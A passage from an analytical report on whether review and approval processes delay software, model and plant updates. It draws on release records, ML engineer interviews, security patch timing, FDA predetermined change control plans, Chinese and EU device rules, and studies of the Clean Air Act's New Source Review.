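The IT Process Institute (ITPI), which Kim co-founded, later compared organisations at different levels of performance. Its *Change Configuration and Release Performance Benchmark* covers 57 practices and 15 performance measures at 341 organisations. Seven groups of practices predicted top performance, but many practices commonly recommended under ITIL, the management framework associated with change advisory boards, did not. ITPI's *Change Configuration and Release Performance Study* reports that one of the seven groups involved linking changes to a database of the organisation's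 systems, which makes it easier to see what a change might affect. The practices and measures form 855 possible pairs, and about 43 would pass a 5% test by chance if the institute tested each separately. Still, the study gives little support to such boards, even though it came from an organisation known for advocating strict control.

For a deployed model, the Visible Ops rule would require someone to authorise and record every retraining, threshold change and added rule. The payment company's analyst would not be allowed to add a rule without telling anyone, but would not have to wait for a monthly meeting to add one.

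### Why machine-learning teams retrain or wait

Software surveys can't fully explain why a team leaves a model unchanged, because retraining also needs recent data and usually labels. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who retrained, deployed and monitored models in areas such as banking, advertising, cybersecurity and self-driving cars. An earlier paper, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), reports more details from the interviews.

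Teams retrained as often as every hour or as rarely as every few months, and no engineer described a scientific method for choosing the interval. One engineer called the choice "finger to the wind". One team's training took three to four hours, so it started a new run whenever the last one finished. Another team retrained daily because a single daily job was simple to manage, and it no longer had to worry about staleness. These schedules differ greatly from the calculated intervals of the cost model and suggest that convenience often matters more than a comparison of risks.

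Some delays would remain even without a review committee. Engineers who waited to update their models often lacked labels. One said that feedback on live predictions always came at least two weeks late, and sometimes not at all. Another's organisation spent two to three years building a process for people to label live data. At one company, nobody touched certain parts of a pipeline because they were already running and the developer who understood them had left.

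Engineers also used workarounds to avoid relabelling data. One engineer's model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which people spell in many ways. Replacing the model would have meant relabelling the training data, so the engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. The payment company's analyst used a similar shortcut, but to avoid a committee. Rules like the engineer's accumulated at several companies. One engineer said that even after the models improved, removing the old rules was too risky because something else might break.

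Some engineers worked around slow code review, which can weaken the tests being reviewed. Their teams kept adding tests as they discovered new failures, and review couldn't keep up, so engineers found it easier to copy the evaluation code and modify their own versions. Elsewhere, every engineer working on one model had a slightly different copy of the evaluation notebook, and the inconsistent standards made later problems harder to trace.

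At another company, a new feature took more than three months to go through the stages of release. About 40% to 50% of ideas reached a first launch, and the company then dropped about half of those for legal, privacy or other reasons, leaving 20% to 25% of the original ideas. Some ideas stopped making sense during the wait because users' behaviour had changed. This is first-hand evidence that a long release process can make an update out of date before it is released. But these were new features, not routine retrainings, and the company may have been right to reject some of them.

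An engineer on one team accepted slower releases after the team introduced a standard evaluation and a queue that it had to process in order. "We'd much rather gate deploying a model than deploy a model that's bad," the engineer said. At a company where some models needed approval from across the organisation, a standard evaluation made approval easier to get, because a custom test was harder to defend when a model brought in a lot of revenue.

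These interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers found their first participants through professional contacts, interviewed only engineers, and did not ask specifically about risk or data governance. "Big org red tape" is among the complaints they list, but their open questions weren't designed to measure how often it delayed an update. *It Comes in Notebooks*, a 2026 study based on interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe, is mostly about an earlier stage, when teams turn prototypes into products.

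The engineers also disagreed about whether review is worthwhile. One said that code review was "just really not worth the effort" because it caught only minor errors. Another remembered a reviewer noticing that a change to the training code had swapped two variables. Training accuracy was high, and the engineer could think of no other way the team would have found the mistake. Both accounts could be accurate. Most reviews may find little while a few catch errors that tests miss, and an engineer who had never seen such an error caught could easily conclude that review was a waste of time.

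## Release, outage and patching records

DORA's surveys depend on what people remember about their releases. Many companies log every software change and every failure, which allows a more direct test of whether small, frequent releases are safer.

### Faster releases at Firefox and Facebook

In 2011 the non-profit Mozilla began releasing a new version of its Firefox browser every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, by Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, puts the industry's traditional cycle at 18 months. After its first release on the new schedule, Mozilla said that small, frequent releases also improved quality, but one release was too little evidence to judge that.

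Khomh (2015) later compared Firefox's rapid releases with its traditional ones on crash rate, the proportion of bugs before and after release, and how long the browser ran before crashing. Under rapid release, users did not experience a significantly higher proportion of bugs, and developers fixed bugs faster, but the browser crashed sooner after users opened it. Khomh attributes some of these results to developers merging code more often and leaving harder bugs for later versions.

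Other studies suggest that difficult or older work could be left waiting. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* cites early research in which rapid releases fixed a smaller proportion of reported bugs. Fixes could still have been faster if developers dealt quickly with the easy bugs and postponed the rest. In *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle*, da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) found that traditional Firefox releases prioritized a backlog of finished fixes, while rapid releases prioritized recent ones. A fix that missed its first release could therefore wait a long time, even with a new version every six weeks. The shorter cycle seems to have affected which problems users had more than it affected the number of problems.

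*Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) examines a larger record from Facebook, covering more than a million code changes and over 4,750 logged failures from 2008 to mid-2014. Employees graded each failure as critical, medium or low priority. The number of developers grew twentyfold, but critical failures per month stayed almost constant regardless of the number of deployments. According to the study's trend lines, 10,000 extra deployments a month came with about 4 more critical failures, 13 more medium-priority ones and 61 more low-priority ones.

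The average deployment therefore became less likely to cause a serious failure, but frequent release may not be the reason. Facebook was also automating its tests and improving its tools. Several of the researchers worked at the companies they studied. When developers shipped unusually large amounts of code between January 2009 and July 2010, urgent fixes increased too, and improving quality afterwards meant shipping somewhat more slowly. Facebook also had colleagues review developers' code, had a release team run extra tests on risky updates, and usually released new software to users in stages.

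Facebook let developers choose between a daily and a weekly release. By the company's own account, the weekly release sometimes contained as many as 10,000 changes by 2016. Facebook then moved its website to nearly continuous release, citing the manual effort of coordinating such large batches. That explanation doesn't show that the batches had been failing more often.

OANDA, a currency-trading firm with about 80 developers, provides a closer comparison because it ran the same software on two schedules. It updated its own trading system continuously. It also supplied the system to several large banks, whose policies did not allow continuous updates, so each release to a bank contained thousands of changes. These releases needed much more testing, and when one failed, the cause was significantly harder to find. By then the developers were working on software several generations newer. Bugs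 that the banks considered non-critical went unfixed for many months, even though they irritated the banks' customers.

This is good evidence that restrictions on updating can produce large batches of changes and out-of-date software. It is weaker evidence about safety, because OANDA kept no database of failures, and Savor and colleagues describe the banks' releases from experience and give no failure counts.

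OANDA also nearly made its approval process heavier after a failure, as DORA says troubled organisations tend to do. A bug had cost the company a significant amount of money within seconds, and senior managers wanted a more complicated approval process and a separate testing team. An investigation found that automated tests had identified the bug before release, but people had disregarded the warnings because the tests raised so many false alarms. An approval board might have ignored the same warnings. The engineers persuaded management to improve the tests instead.

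### Quiet weeks and postponed changes

Other evidence from Facebook favours restraint in making changes. *Fail at Scale*, an article in acmqueue, examines incidents in which Facebook missed its internal reliability targets, most of them too minor for users to notice. Far fewer incidents happened at weekends, although traffic was steady all week. In one six-month period, the only two weeks without incidents were Christmas week and the week when employees were expected to write reviews of each other's work.

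The week of peer reviews is more informative than Christmas week, when users may behave differently and fewer staff are at work. Peer reviews occupy the staff without affecting the users, so the most likely reason Facebook's systems failed less is that employees were changing them less.

That does not show whether a freeze reduces total harm. Suppose a website has ten incidents a week, eight caused by changes. A four-week freeze avoids 32 incidents. If the staff then release all the postponed changes, and each is as risky as before, the 32 incidents happen after the freeze instead. If the postponed changes also conflict with each other, there will be more than 32. The freeze prevents incidents only if the staff drop some of the changes or use the time to test them better. It can still reduce harm by moving incidents to a time when they do less harm, which is a good reason for a shop to freeze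 its website before Christmas.

A fair test would count incidents during freezes and for several weeks afterwards, along with any harm from the delayed changes. Such counts seem scarce. At Facebook, the lull did not last, since every week of the six months except those two had at least one incident.

An Australian health agency's patching log shows how a short freeze can cause a longer delay. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the agency planned a freeze from 15 November to 3 December 2019. For one group of systems, staff moved the November patches to the first week of December and cancelled the December round. Moving patches off their standard dates also meant that the contractor's staff spent 15 to 20 hours a month redoing schedules.

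### When to install a security patch

A security patch is an update that closes a hole attackers could use. Of the parallels for which there are measurements, patching is the closest to updating an ageing model, because software with a known hole becomes more dangerous over time even if nobody changes it. Installing a patch can also do damage, as CrowdStrike's faulty security update did in 2024.

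*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) models the choice between installing a patch immediately, which risks undiscovered bugs, and waiting, which risks an attack. LWN's *When should one apply security patches?* describes the model as two curves. The first is the expected cost of a failed update (the cost of recovery multiplied by the chance of failure), which falls as vendors correct their mistakes. The second is the expected cost of an attack, which rises as more attackers learn about the vulnerability. The best time to patch is where the curves cross.

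The researchers also measured how often patches needed correcting. One of them, Shostack, wrote in *Microsoft and Security*, a message to a security mailing list, that vendors eventually replaced about one patch in six, mostly within about 30 days. The researchers did not examine how severe the faults were.

Combining these figures with invented costs illustrates the trade-off. Suppose one patch in six is faulty, a faulty patch costs $6,000, and vendors correct the faults at a steady rate over 30 days. The expected cost of faults is then $1,000 for a patch installed on the first day and falls to zero by day 30. Suppose also that the expected cost of an attack grows with the square of the wait and reaches $1,500 by day 30.

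| Day of installation | Expected cost of a faulty patch | Expected cost of an attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 10 | $667 | $167 | $833 |
| 20 | $333 | $667 | $1,000 |
| 30 | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

The total is lowest on day 10, when waiting another day would increase attack risk by as much as it reduced patch risk. The two curves cross later, at about day 16, so with costs defined this way the crossing point is only a rough guide to the best day. If attacks become five times as costly or as likely, the best day is day 2. An organisation that still waited ten days would then have an expected cost of $1,500 instead of $967.

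People may also misjudge the risks of both patching and waiting. Shostack points out that "bad patches stand out in an admin's memory", while patches that work are forgettable. In later slides, Shostack adds that organisations judge IT staff by uptime and security staff by break-ins, so the two groups fight over when to patch. A model review committee that gets blamed for bad updates, but not for missed fraud, has a similar reason to wait.

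AI now finds vulnerabilities much faster, which makes it harder to choose between patching quickly and testing fully. In November 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier, according to Reuters' *Patching in the AI age* (2026). One security executive told Reuters that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. That month a series of outages hit banks, airlines and government agencies. Forlini's *A failure of implementation* (2026) reports that a US senator's office blamed botched patches for outages at banks and the National Security Agency.

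However, patches may not explain most of the outages. *Incidents in the news*, a post on the software failure blog Surfing Complexity, lists nine incidents from 12 to 17 November. Only the NSA's was explicitly reported to involve fixing vulnerabilities. Apple blamed an internal update, and the leading explanation for a nationwide halt to US flights was the installation of a new router. So three of the nine had a reported link to some kind of change, though the causes of several others were unknown. A list of outages also leaves out the attacks that patches prevented. One expert quoted by Forlini compares patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than a collapse.

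Organisations don't have to rush every patch. Researchers publicly disclosed about 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, but attackers were known to have exploited only 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. Patching those quickly and testing the other patches for longer would reduce the risk of both attacks and faulty updates, although nobody can identify every dangerous vulnerability in advance.

### Why patches waited in healthcare

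Dissanayake and colleagues studied what delays patches at an Australian agency that had hired a multinational company to patch its 1,500 servers. The researchers analysed the two organisations' shared task log from October 2016 to May 2021 and sat in on 66 of their meetings. Of 232 completed tasks, 132 were late and 57 were on time. The researchers excluded the rest for reasons such as a missing end date. The log may over-represent difficult patches, since routine ones would have given the teams less to discuss.

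Most late tasks had several causes. The researchers identified 417 in total, and the table shows the most common.

| Cause of delay | Share of causes |
|---|---|
| Poor coordination, including slow approval by customers | 24.9% |
| Late reports, schedules or other information | 16.8% |
| Complex or faulty patches | 13.7% |
| Work that needed human expertise | 13.4% |
| Too few staff, or too little equipment or time | 9.6% |
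| Management approval, freezes and holidays | 7.4% |
| Limits on when systems could be offline | 6.0% |
| Limitations of software tools | 4.6% |

The table has no separate row for slow approval. Slow approval contributes to the rows for coordination, management approval and limits on downtime, which together make up about 38% of the causes. Those rows also include missed emails and year-end holidays, so slow approval must account for less than that. Most of the recorded causes would therefore have remained even if nobody had needed permission.

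The percentages measure how often each cause occurred, not how many days it added, and some approvals took a long time. In one case, overnight backups were slowing down patching, so staff asked to patch a server at a different time of day. Five weeks later, the business side still hadn't answered. In another, the company needed approval for a price quote before it could replace an outdated web browser. The task should have taken a week but took 11 months. According to the log, the quote was still awaiting confirmation six weeks after the company submitted it.

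Other approvals clearly protected patients. Even with permission to patch, staff phoned the ambulance service first to avoid shutting down a system at a dangerous moment. The agency also had a fast route for urgent work, with a 48-hour target for high-risk patches. Less important patches waited for the next monthly cycle. The study doesn't report how many attacks the delays allowed or how many failures the approvals prevented, so it can't show whether the agency was too cautious.

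### More changes than people can review

AI coding tools now let developers propose changes faster than their colleagues can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted to double their output, using data on 196,212 code changes proposed between January 2024 and April 2026. The average number of changes each active developer proposed per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

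Total changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company filled most of the gap with automated review.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |

Because the total had tripled, these percentages imply that the number of changes no person had reviewed rose about ninefold. Human reviewers also wrote comments on about two-thirds more changes than before. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

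The share of changes that reversed an earlier one, a common sign of a mistake, did not rise. The lost human reviews may have been catching few serious errors, or the automated reviewers may have caught those errors instead. But He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects and incidents, and that the share can look better simply because the total is growing. The number of reversals per developer increased by about 1.4 times, while all changes increased by about 1.8 times. Users are affected by the number of failures rather than the percentage, so a steady rate of mistakes can still mean more harm.

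It is unclear how common this loss of human review is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source AI projects and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most changes made by people working with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributions from people with little ownership of the code received less scrutiny than those from core members, although they would seem to need more.

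The health agency and the software company both had more updates than people could easily handle. The agency's patches waited, but the software company had a public target for output, so its changes went ahead with less thorough human review. A shortage of reviewers therefore doesn't always leave a system out of date, because an organisation can instead keep the same review process on paper while its reviewers check much less.

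### From code to models

OANDA had difficulty tracing faults in large releases, and tracing them should be at least as hard with models. A crash usually produces an error message that points to part of the code, but a slight rise in the amount of fraud a model misses may come with no such clue.

The drop in incidents during Facebook's quiet weeks is a much poorer guide to what happens when AI models are left unchanged. Code that nobody changes mostly keeps doing the same job, apart from its security holes, so fewer incidents are a real short-term benefit. A fraud model left unchanged could have just as few incidents while becoming out of date.

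Waiting to install a patch is useful because other organisations install it first and report its faults. A company that buys a language model from a vendor can benefit in the same way by letting other customers try a new version first. But nobody else uses the payment company's own fraud model, so the company learns nothing new about a candidate in the four weeks between committee meetings unless someone is testing it.

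The steady rate of reversals at the software company is the hardest result to apply to models. Developers reverse a change when they notice a problem, but a model's problems can take months to notice. Suppose the payment company handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its old model misses 20% of the frauds, and a faulty update misses 25%. If the company tries the update on 1% of payments, the update will miss about 2.5 frauds a day where the old model would have missed 2. The company would need about 67 days of data for an 80% chance of distinguishing the increase from luck, and then at least another month for cardholders to dispute the latest payments.

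The company's 16-day rollout would probably miss this fault if the update handled only a small share of payments for most of that time. Trying the update on half of all payments would produce enough data in about three days, but would expose 50 times as many customers to the worse model. Disputes would take just as long to arrive, so unless the company paused the trial, the faulty model would keep running on half of all payments for at least a month before anyone could see the result.

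## The record of regulated industries

A software company can change its own review process at any time, but medical device makers and power plant owners have to follow the government's. Government rules often apply to some firms and not to others, or become stricter on a known date. Researchers can sometimes use these differences to separate the effect of review from problems the firm already had, which they couldn't do with the DORA surveys.

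### Locked algorithms

In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still authorising only locked algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. A locked algorithm can still be updated. The maker of a tumour detector, for example, can retrain it in-house, lock the new version and offer it to hospitals. But the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA generally requires a further application when a device changes after release.

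The type of application needed for a change depends on how the device reached the market. Most AI devices are cleared through a 510(k), an application showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A changed version generally needs a new 510(k). High-risk devices need premarket approval, which is more demanding, and their makers file a supplement to that approval for each change that affects safety or effectiveness.

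Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) predicted in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* that makers would "probably be inclined not to update" under these rules, because of the cost and effort of an application and because proposing an update signals a flaw in the current product. If the FDA then refuses the update or takes a long time to decide, the maker has to keep selling a product it has just described as improvable.

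In the earlier cost model, the risk of sending this signal would add to K, the team's cost per review. Suppose the paperwork costs $40,000 and a review has a one-in-ten chance of ending in a refusal or long delay that would cost $200,000 in lost sales. The expected cost of a review is then $60,000. If review is heavy and a bad update does $100,000 of harm, the team's best interval between updates grows from 9.1 weeks to 11.0 weeks.

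Gerke and colleagues offered no data on how often makers had held back an update, so their argument is a prediction. It is plausible, but it leaves out the reasons a maker might update anyway, such as a competitor with a better product or a hospital that threatens to cancel its contract.

The paper's main proposal would add to the burden of review. Gerke and colleagues want regulators to examine how doctors and nurses react to a device as well as how accurate it is. They use an FDA example in which a maker retrains an alarm for patients whose condition is becoming unstable. The new version catches the same share of cases, with the same share of false alarms, but warns staff 15 minutes before the instability begins. Staff may learn to distrust an alarm that sounds well before anything seems wrong, and respond to it less often, even though the earlier warning looks like a clear improvement.

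In breast cancer screening, doctors who used detection software had similarly performed no better than before, and in some ways worse. Reviewers who consider only the software's accuracy could therefore approve a harmful update. But Gerke and colleagues acknowledge that testing how people use every new version would take time and money, and might discourage makers from proposing useful updates.

### Changes approved in advance

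The FDA proposed a way to reduce the number of applications in 2019, and Congress authorised it in 2022. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a set of future changes along with the device itself, and the maker can later carry out those changes without a new application. Carvalho (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, describes what a plan must contain. For an invented tumour detector, the process might work as follows:

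1. The maker describes the changes it expects to make. It plans to retrain the detector every year on scans from more hospitals, and to accept images from two more brands of scanner. It states whether each change will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. The maker writes a protocol for carrying out the changes. The protocol explains how the maker will collect and label new scans, retrain the detector, test it, release it and inform users. It also sets the pass mark in advance: the new version must find at least 90% of tumours in scans that the maker has kept out of training.
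3. The maker assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. Considering them together helps to prevent bio-creep.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the original device.
5. A year after release, the maker retrains the detector and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the maker releases it, records what changed and tells users. If it fails, hospitals keep the old version.

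A plan covers only the changes it describes. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan doesn't give a maker blanket permission to let a device learn by itself, add new medical uses or replace the model. The tumour detector's maker would still need a new application before selling it to detect fractures.

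The update to Fibresolve, the lung-diagnosis software mentioned earlier, was of this kind. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* explains that the FDA authorised a plan together with the original device, so the makers did not have to apply again when they retrained the software. They made sure no patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets.

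A plan moves much of the maker's review burden to the start. The delay before each later update can shrink to the time needed for training and testing. But the maker has to describe its changes before it knows which ones it will need, and that work is wasted if it never uses the plan. If writing a plan takes as much work as two ordinary applications, a maker that expects to update only once has no reason to write one.

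### How many makers have a plan

Few AI devices have predetermined change control plans so far. For *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices they found, 43 (5.4%) had an authorised plan, according to a news report by Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

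Plans became much more common during the three years that average covers. Carvalho counted only 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024, which suggests that the FDA authorised about 28 more in 2025. If it authorised similar numbers of AI devices in each of the three years, about one in ten of those from 2025 had a plan. The FDA published its final guidance on plans only in December 2024, so makers may have been waiting for it. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found a similar pattern in radiology, where 22 of the 34 AI devices with plans by April 2026 had received clearance in 2025.

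Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers remain "unidentified". Makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience alone doesn't seem to explain the low uptake. Plans might take too much time or money to write, or changes might be too hard to predict, but the study didn't test either explanation.

Despite the low uptake, devices without a plan may have been updated. Their makers can file a new application for each change. US rules don't require a new 510(k) for a change that could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so some updates leave no public record. Other devices may not have needed an update yet, since the oldest in the study were only about three years old. The German hospital models described earlier performed well for that long unchanged.

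The available figures are indirect, and counts of actual updates would be much better evidence. Carvalho reports that by the end of 2024 the FDA had received 53,315 supplements for the 1,678 devices with premarket approval. That is an average of about 32 per device, although the paper prints 3177, apparently because of a lost decimal point. The makers of these high-risk devices therefore do apply to change them despite the burden. However, the total covers every type of device and goes back decades, and products with long histories probably account for much of it. It also excludes any changes that makers decided not to propose.

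The radiology study counted 1,080 submissions for 870 different AI devices, which gives a rough idea of how often makers apply again. About one submission in five was a repeat, and at most 210 of the devices (24%) had more than one submission. The rest may have had small updates that needed no new application, or no updates at all. Some of the repeats may have been for new uses rather than better models.

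To find out whether review delays updates, researchers would need to know when a maker had a better version ready and when hospitals began using it. They could then compare similar devices with and without plans. That comparison could still mislead, because a maker has more reason to ask for a plan if it intends to update often.

A plan doesn't guarantee updates either. The radiology study found that the public summaries of plans didn't specify how much drift would lead the maker to retrain. A maker could therefore have permission to retrain its detector every year and never do so.

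The summaries are incomplete in other ways. In Dabek and colleagues' study, 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. Of the plans that explained how the maker would notify users, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 33% used messages in the software. Doctors who had learned to correct for a model's errors could easily miss a new line in the instructions.

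### The claim that 78% of manufacturers stopped updating

One review seems to offer the direct evidence that uptake figures can't. In *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compare the rules for medical AI in five regions. They write that 78% of manufacturers suspended algorithm updates because of the cost of recertification, which left hospitals with "frozen AI" systems. They attribute this finding to Gerke and colleagues and cite one other paper in support.

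Gerke and colleagues make the prediction described above, but they did not survey manufacturers, and their article doesn't contain the figure of 78%. The other paper, *Supervision System of AI-based Software as a Medical Device* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), reviews Chinese and foreign regulations and recommends reforms. It has no survey of manufacturers either. The most similar statistic in it is that software defects caused 16.91% of 136 serious device recalls, which has nothing to do with recertification.

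The 78% figure therefore has no known source, and it isn't evidence that review stops updates. It would also have been hard to measure at the time, because few manufacturers had an approved algorithm that they could have stopped updating. According to the 2022 paper, the FDA had authorised only a little over 30 AI software products, and China had approved 12 in its highest-risk class. Someone may have surveyed manufacturers elsewhere, but anyone who wants to use the figure would need to find that survey first.

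### What counts as a change in China and the EU

China's regulator distinguishes between changes to an algorithm and changes to its training data when deciding which updates need a new approval. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes the regulator's 2022 guideline, which covers AI devices from the first design to later software updates. Algorithm-driven updates, such as those that change the algorithm's structure or replace all the old training data, usually need a new approval. Data-driven updates, which only add training data, need one if the software's results on the same test set differ by a statistically significant amount from those at the last registration.

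This rule lets a maker update a model without new approval as long as its measured performance hardly changes. But a retrained model needs approval whether it performs significantly better or significantly worse, so the most useful updates wait the longest. The rule covers both because a large change in either direction means that hospitals would no longer be using the product the regulator assessed.

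The result also depends on the size of the test set. Suppose retraining raises a detector's success rate from 90% to 93%. In a test set with 200 tumours, the new version might find eight that the old one missed and miss two that the old one found. That difference isn't statistically significant, so the maker could release the update without a new approval. With 2,000 tumours and the same proportions, the difference would be highly significant, so a maker that tests more thoroughly would face more review.

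The EU pays more attention to whether the provider foresaw the change. Under the AI Act, changes that the provider described in the original assessment aren't substantial modifications, so the description works much like one of the FDA's plans. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be.

AI devices in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has no direct equivalent. Under the regulation, most decisions about device changes fall to makers, through their quality systems, and to notified bodies, which certify devices. Official guidance on "significant" changes covers only devices still on sale under certificates from the previous rules. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of guidance on continuous validation of adaptive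 algorithms among the regulation's gaps.

The two approaches can lead to opposite results. If a maker replaces a detector's neural network with one of a different design and accuracy stays the same, the Chinese rule usually requires a new approval. The AI Act doesn't require a new assessment if the maker planned and documented the replacement from the start. If the maker instead adds data and accuracy rises unexpectedly, the Chinese rule requires approval, while under the AI Act it depends on whether the change affects compliance or the device's purpose. Carvalho considers the Act's definition too vague to settle such cases. A Chinese maker can work out its obligations from a test result, but a maker in Europe may have to pay for legal advice to find out whether it needs a review.

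Japan lets makers submit a plan for later changes, as the FDA does. Japan also requires that the changes only improve performance, according to the 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues. This prevents a gradual decline if makers can measure performance accurately, but many small improvements in Sunaryono's study disappeared on new data.

### Old power plants and the cost of modifying them

Stronger evidence on whether review discourages updates comes from US air pollution law. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to strict standards for new power plants but exempted existing ones. Its supporters expected cleaner plants to replace the old ones over time, but the exemption gave owners a reason to keep rebuilding their old plants instead. Congress responded in 1977 by adding New Source Review, which the National Academies' *Regulatory Overview* describes as a pair of programmes whose requirements an owner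 must meet before building or modifying a large source of pollution. An old plant lost its exemption if its owner made a major modification, but routine maintenance didn't count.

It was not always clear which changes counted as major modifications. In 2000 Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would use less fuel and break down less often. An Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official ruled that this would be a major modification. The company eventually agreed to keep the plant's output at its earlier level, which reduced the benefit of the new blades. The ruling had some basis, because a more efficient plant is cheaper to run, so its owner may run it for more hours and produce more pollution in total.

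*The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) gives a similar example from housing. In many US states, homeowners who do a large renovation may have to meet the standards for new buildings. To avoid this, they may hire unlicensed contractors or plan the work to keep enough of the old structure. An AI team does much the same when it presents a change as a rule or a setting so that the change won't count as a new model.

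**Modifications in New York.** *The Unintended Disincentive In The Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004) studied more than 2,500 decisions about modifying industrial plants and more than 2,200 about closing them in New York State between 1980 and 1990. It compared counties that failed federal air-quality standards with counties that met them, because New Source Review is usually more expensive to comply with in the failing counties. If the review discourages modifications, owners there should make fewer of them than owners elsewhere.

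Owners did make fewer modifications in the counties with dirty air, so the review slowed improvements to old plants. It did little to speed up the closure of dirty plants. The comparison is better than DORA's because a county's air quality doesn't depend mainly on how well one plant manages its changes. But counties with dirty air may differ in other ways, such as how fast their industries are growing.

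Bushnell and Wolfram compared coal plants before and after a change in enforcement. In 1998 the EPA asked several power companies about past work on their plants, and in November 1999 the government sued seven companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over modifications made as long as 15 to 20 years earlier. It sought penalties of up to $27,500 per day for each violation and wanted the plants to install modern controls or close. Owners who had considered their work routine maintenance now had reason to fear that any large repair would end their exemption from those controls.

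The comparison group was coal plants that already had scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust. Their owners had much less to fear from enforcement, because scrubbers were by far the most expensive equipment that regulators would require after a review. If, for instance, spending fell by 8% at plants without scrubbers and by 3% at plants with them, the estimated effect of enforcement would be a fall of five percentage points. Subtracting the 3% removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a fall in demand for electricity.

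The method works only if spending in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and Bushnell and Wolfram found that the trends had differed before 1998. Plants with scrubbers were also younger and larger. The simplest comparison suggested that threatened plants had invested slightly more, although the difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers allowed small plants and young plants to follow their own trends, the estimate changed direction. The result deserves some caution because it depends so much on these adjustments.

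The published version, *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2012), concludes that stronger enforcement reduced capital spending at the vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions. The 2006 draft found no sign that fuel efficiency got worse, although the power industry had predicted that the policy would prevent improvements in efficiency. Owners may have postponed projects that mattered little for efficiency, or the harm may have appeared too late for the study to detect. Power companies had also needed permits for their sulphur emissions since the 1990s, which gave the owners of old plants a separate reason to limit those emissions.

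**Effects on pollution.** A study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, described by Bushnell and Wolfram, found that between 1969 and 1983 stricter rules for new plants led power companies to keep older equipment, but the extra age had no significant effect on total emissions. In *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, Keohane, Mansur and Voynov found that plants with a higher estimated risk of facing one of the 1999 lawsuits cut their emissions just before the government sued, so the threat of enforcement may have reduced pollution in the short run.

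Bialek and co-authors (2022) estimate that exempt boilers would have emitted a third less per year if they had been subject to New Source Review. The exemption led owners to keep old boilers open longer and run them more, and the boilers also produced more pollution per unit of electricity. The researchers put the cost of the additional sulphur pollution at up to $65 billion a year, which they describe as a rough calculation.

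| Study | What it compared | Investment and age of plants | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | Power companies under stricter and looser local rules | Older equipment | No significant effect |
| List and colleagues | Counties with dirty and clean air | Fewer modifications, little effect on closures | Not among the reported results |
| Bushnell and Wolfram | Coal plants without and with scrubbers | Less capital spending | No discernible effect |
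| Keohane and colleagues | Plants more and less likely to face lawsuits | Not among the reported results | Fell just before the lawsuits |
| Bialek and co-authors | Exempt boilers as they were, and as they would have been under review | Later closures, heavier use | A third lower without the exemption |

These studies are good evidence that people modify things less when a modification triggers an expensive review, but much weaker evidence that the missing modifications did harm. The largest estimate of harm is for the exemption that let old plants avoid the standards new ones had to meet. Lighter review of modifications would not have removed that harm and might have helped owners keep old plants running longer.

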